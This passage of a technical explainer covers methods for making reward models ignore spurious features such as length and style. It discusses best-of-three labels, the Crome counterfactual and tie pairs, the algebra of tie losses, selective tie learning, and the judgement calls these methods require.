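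$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi^\top \psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}.$$

Both parts contribute to the score, but training requires the contribution of the stated reason, $\phi_{\parallel}$, to predict the choice by itself. The strict version also pushes the contributions of the remainder, $\phi_{\perp}$, to be equal for the two behaviours, so that colour can't explain the choice if it belongs to the remainder. A looser version only requires the stated reason to account for more of the difference than the remainder does. Hwang and colleagues recommend the looser version when many different reasons could explain the choices, as is usual with text.

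In simulated robot tasks, the method improved reward accuracy by up to 1.5 times over the baselines when correlations from training no longer held at test time, and at best doubled performance on new tasks. These results don't justify expecting gains that large from preference labels for text, because the reasons in these tasks refer to simple physical properties. People's stated reasons for choosing a response can be vague or wrong, as Wu's switched choices showed.

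The argument in the box example also has a gap, because the network that produces $\phi$ is still learning. If every large box in its training data is red, it could represent redness along the direction for "large". The written reason helps most when raters also give it for boxes of other colours, or when they give colour as the reason in other comparisons. Written reasons reduce the need for varied examples, but probably don't remove it.

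### Choosing the best of three

Raters could also pick the best of three responses instead of the better of two. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* proves that this can reveal whether people who like one response also tend to like another, which pairwise choices can't reveal.

The paper models people's scores for a set of responses as normally distributed, with an average for each response and a correlation for each pair of responses. It proves that for three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations predict the same pairwise win rates. People's choices among three responses at a time narrow these down to one combination, apart from shifts and rescalings of the scores that don't affect any choice.

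Suppose three responses, two bulleted lists and one paragraph, are equally popular on average in two populations. In the first, people's tastes for the three are independent. In the second, anyone who likes one list likes the other almost equally, while taste for the paragraph is independent.

| | Independent tastes | The lists appeal to the same people |
|---|---|---|
| Any response against any other | 50% | 50% |
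| First list is the best of three | 33% | 25% |
| Second list is the best of three | 33% | 25% |
| Paragraph is the best of three | 33% | 50% |

The pairwise results are identical in the two populations, so collecting more pairs would not distinguish them. When raters choose among three responses, the lists split the votes of people who like lists. The Bradley–Terry model, extended to three options, predicts that each response gets 33% of the votes in both populations.

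Triples, in which a rater picks one of three responses, identify how people's tastes for *whole* responses are correlated. A rater who picks an accurate, long, friendly response over two others hasn't revealed which of those features mattered. Triples help a developer predict what a particular user will like from that user's earlier choices, but separating the effect of accuracy from that of length still requires responses in which the two vary separately.

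The experiments tested this use by giving a model a person's ranking of four items and having it predict which of two others that person would prefer. On synthetic data with equal averages and strong correlations, the model trained on triples was right 79% of the time, while the same model trained on pairs did no better than chance. The tests with human data used sushi, jokes and films rather than language-model responses, and the gains were small. For one sushi dataset, accuracy was 68% with triples, 65% with pairs and 66% for a model that ignores correlations. On most of the film data, the model trained on triples only matched the one that ignores correlations.

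Another obstacle is the number of labels required. The paper proves that every pair of items has to appear together many times, and a thousand responses form almost 500,000 pairs. Developers would have to use labels on some responses to learn about similar ones, for example through embeddings. But some developers may already have suitable labels. A full ranking of four responses, like those OpenAI collected for InstructGPT, shows which response is best in any group of three. Splitting the ranking into six pairs and treating them as unrelated discards that information.

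### Crome: changing quality and tying the rest

Developers who have a fixed set of labels can still add training pairs. Srivastava and colleagues propose Crome, a method that adds two kinds of pairs, both written or assembled with help from the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash.

For the first kind, Gemini lists the qualities that should make an answer to the prompt good, such as factuality or relevance, then rewrites a response to make one of them better or worse. If it changes the storage time for rice from four days to two weeks and leaves the rest alone, the original should be preferred, and the reason can't be length or tone. Gemini's edits may also change other things, as GPT-4o's did in the rewriting experiments.

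The second kind consists of ties, which Crome makes by attaching two responses to an unrelated question. Two responses about rice are both useless as answers to "What is the capital of Peru?", so the reward model should score them equally even if one is longer and friendlier. Crome then keeps only the added pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or scores with low confidence, and trains on them together with the original labels.

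The team trained on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI judge, and tested on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The table shows accuracy for Bradley–Terry reward models based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. RRM is an earlier method that also adds off-topic pairs and ties.

| Part of RewardBench | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
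| Hard chat | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| Safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| Reasoning | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| Average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

Crome's advantage over RRM comes mostly from safety, and it does worse than RRM on both kinds of chat. Its gains on reWordBench, which edits responses without changing their meaning, are more relevant to whether a reward model ignores irrelevant features. Even when a weaker model did Crome's rewriting, Crome scored 67.9% on reWordBench, against 64.7% for RRM and 60.0% for ordinary training, in the version that reads both responses together. None of the training used new human labels, so the results show that Crome makes reward models more robust on these benchmarks, but not whether people would prefer the outcome.

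A reward model could satisfy the ties with unrelated questions by learning to ignore length only when a response is off-topic. The team's comparison of different ties suggests that the model learns more than this, because every version with ties beat the version without them. These off-topic ties did best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties came from rewriting the losing response to match the winner's content while keeping its original style.

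### How a tie lowers the weight on a feature

A tie label pushes two scores together. Write $d$ for the gap between them. The usual loss for a tie averages the losses for the two possible winners:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(d) + \log \sigma(-d)\big].$$

The loss on a pair labelled as a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the gap $d$ between the two responses' rewards is zero, and rises to 1.13 at a gap of 2. Training pushes the gap towards zero with strength $\tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(d/2)$. If the responses differ only in length, only the weight on length can produce a gap, so training reduces that weight.

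Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse the effect on the final weights, using an approximation that holds when score gaps are small. They study direct preference optimization, but the algebra is the same for a simple reward model. Take two features, quality and length, each scaled so that its squared difference between the responses averages 1. Let $\mu_Q$ and $\mu_L$ be how much more of each feature the winner has on average, let $\rho$ be the average product of the two differences, and let $t$ measure the amount of tie data. A value of $t = 1$ means as many ties as ordinary pairs, with length differences of typical size. Solving for the weight on length gives

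$$w_L = \frac{2(\mu_L - \rho\,\mu_Q)}{1 + t - \rho^2}.$$

A tie has no winner and no difference in quality, so it adds nothing to the numerator and only increases the denominator. With $\mu_Q = 0.10$, $\mu_L = 0.08$ and $\rho = 0.3$, the weights are as follows.

| Ties per ordinary pair | Weight on length | Weight on quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.110 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.052 | 0.184 |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.194 |

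The weight on quality rises because quality now accounts for choices that length accounted for before. Collecting additional ordinary labels would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.110.

Moya and colleagues conclude that the weight on an irrelevant feature is generally not zero if winners have more of the feature on average or if it correlates with quality. But these two influences can cancel. If raters respond only to quality and the model measures quality fully, winners should be longer by only $\rho\,\mu_Q = 0.03$, and the weight on length is zero even without ties. The additional 0.05 in the example must arise either because raters like length itself or because length is a proxy for some quality that the model doesn't measure, such as useful detail. Ties remove the weight in both cases.

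Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, study which ties a developer should use when only a few can be included. They first train a model on the ordinary labels, then rank the available ties by the gap between the scores the model gives the two responses. The model learns nothing from a tie it already scores equally, while a large gap shows that it is relying on something it should ignore. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that choosing the ties with the largest gaps is the best rule among those that use only the gaps.

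They tested it on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters in two tasks. In the first, the model recommends one of two hotels. A formula based on price, distance, star rating and some noise determines which hotel is better, and seven other details, such as the building's age, correlate with quality in the training data. In the second, the safer of two responses is always preferred and usually contains more emoji. The test data reversed these correlations. Each result below used 500 ties.

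| How the ties were selected | Accuracy on hotels | Accuracy on emoji |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| Largest gaps | 92.1% | 68.4% |

In the hotel task, the model did better with 300 selected ties than with 750 random ones. But Moya and colleagues built the correlations themselves and knew exactly which details to change to make a tie. The hotel labels are synthetic, and in the emoji task the responses are real but a fixed rule picks the winner. The researchers say they haven't addressed how to construct reliable ties for natural preference data.

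Ties can also reduce performance if the training method doesn't account for them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance on translation and summarization dropped when tied pairs were added to ordinary training. The drop disappeared with variants that give a tie its own probability. These ties were pairs with no clear winner, which may differ in many ways at once, unlike pairs edited to change only the emoji.

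### Who decides that a feature is irrelevant?

Each of these training methods requires a decision about what should count. The decision is most explicit in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025). Its method, confusingly also called PRISM, takes a list of shortcuts such as length, tone and sycophancy, and penalizes the reward model when its scores correlate with any of them. Crome needs no such list, but it relies on Gemini to name the qualities that should matter, and any quality Gemini omits gets little protection. Tie training requires someone to judge that an edit is neutral.

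A penalty on the correlation between reward and length can apply even to a reward model that scores responses correctly. In the earlier example of useful facts and padding, the facts in a response correlated with its length at 0.71. A reward model that scored responses perfectly by their facts would have the same correlation with length. The penalty of Ye and colleagues includes the square of that correlation, so the perfect model would incur a penalty of 0.5 and could reduce it only by giving less credit for facts. Labeling padded and unpadded copies of the same facts as ties avoids this problem, provided the edit doesn't change the facts.

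For some features, no edit can change the style without changing the content. Suppose a developer decides that hedging is a matter of style, and labels "rice keeps for three to four days" and "rice probably keeps for three to four days" as a tie. The reward model learns to ignore "probably", including in answers where the uncertainty is real and the user needs to know about it. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that changing either style or content can change the other, which is one reason they prefer ties with unrelated questions, which require no edit to the style.

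Tie training also depends on how well someone can judge that two responses are equally good. In a discussion under *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a blog post about the original paper, a commenter imagines judging quality with either little effort or a lot. The blogger agrees that ties based on careful judgments can reduce the weight on whatever fools a hurried rater, but replies that they can't make the model better than those judgments. If a fact-checker misses an error, the tie may teach the reward model that the error doesn't matter.

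The theory behind ties assumes that raters' preferences stay the same when only the irrelevant feature changes. Developers can test this by showing raters the edited pairs without the tie labels. If raters split evenly and don't divide into groups with opposite tastes, a tie label accurately records their preferences. If 60% choose the friendlier copy, a developer who labels the pair a tie is overruling them, as Movva and colleagues did when they swapped the Arena's refusal labels. Overruling raters may be justified for flattery or dangerous requests, but it is harder to justify for warmth or for the choice between lists and paragraphs. An estimated 18% of Community Alignment's raters disagree with the majority on that choice, and a single tie label would ignore both groups.
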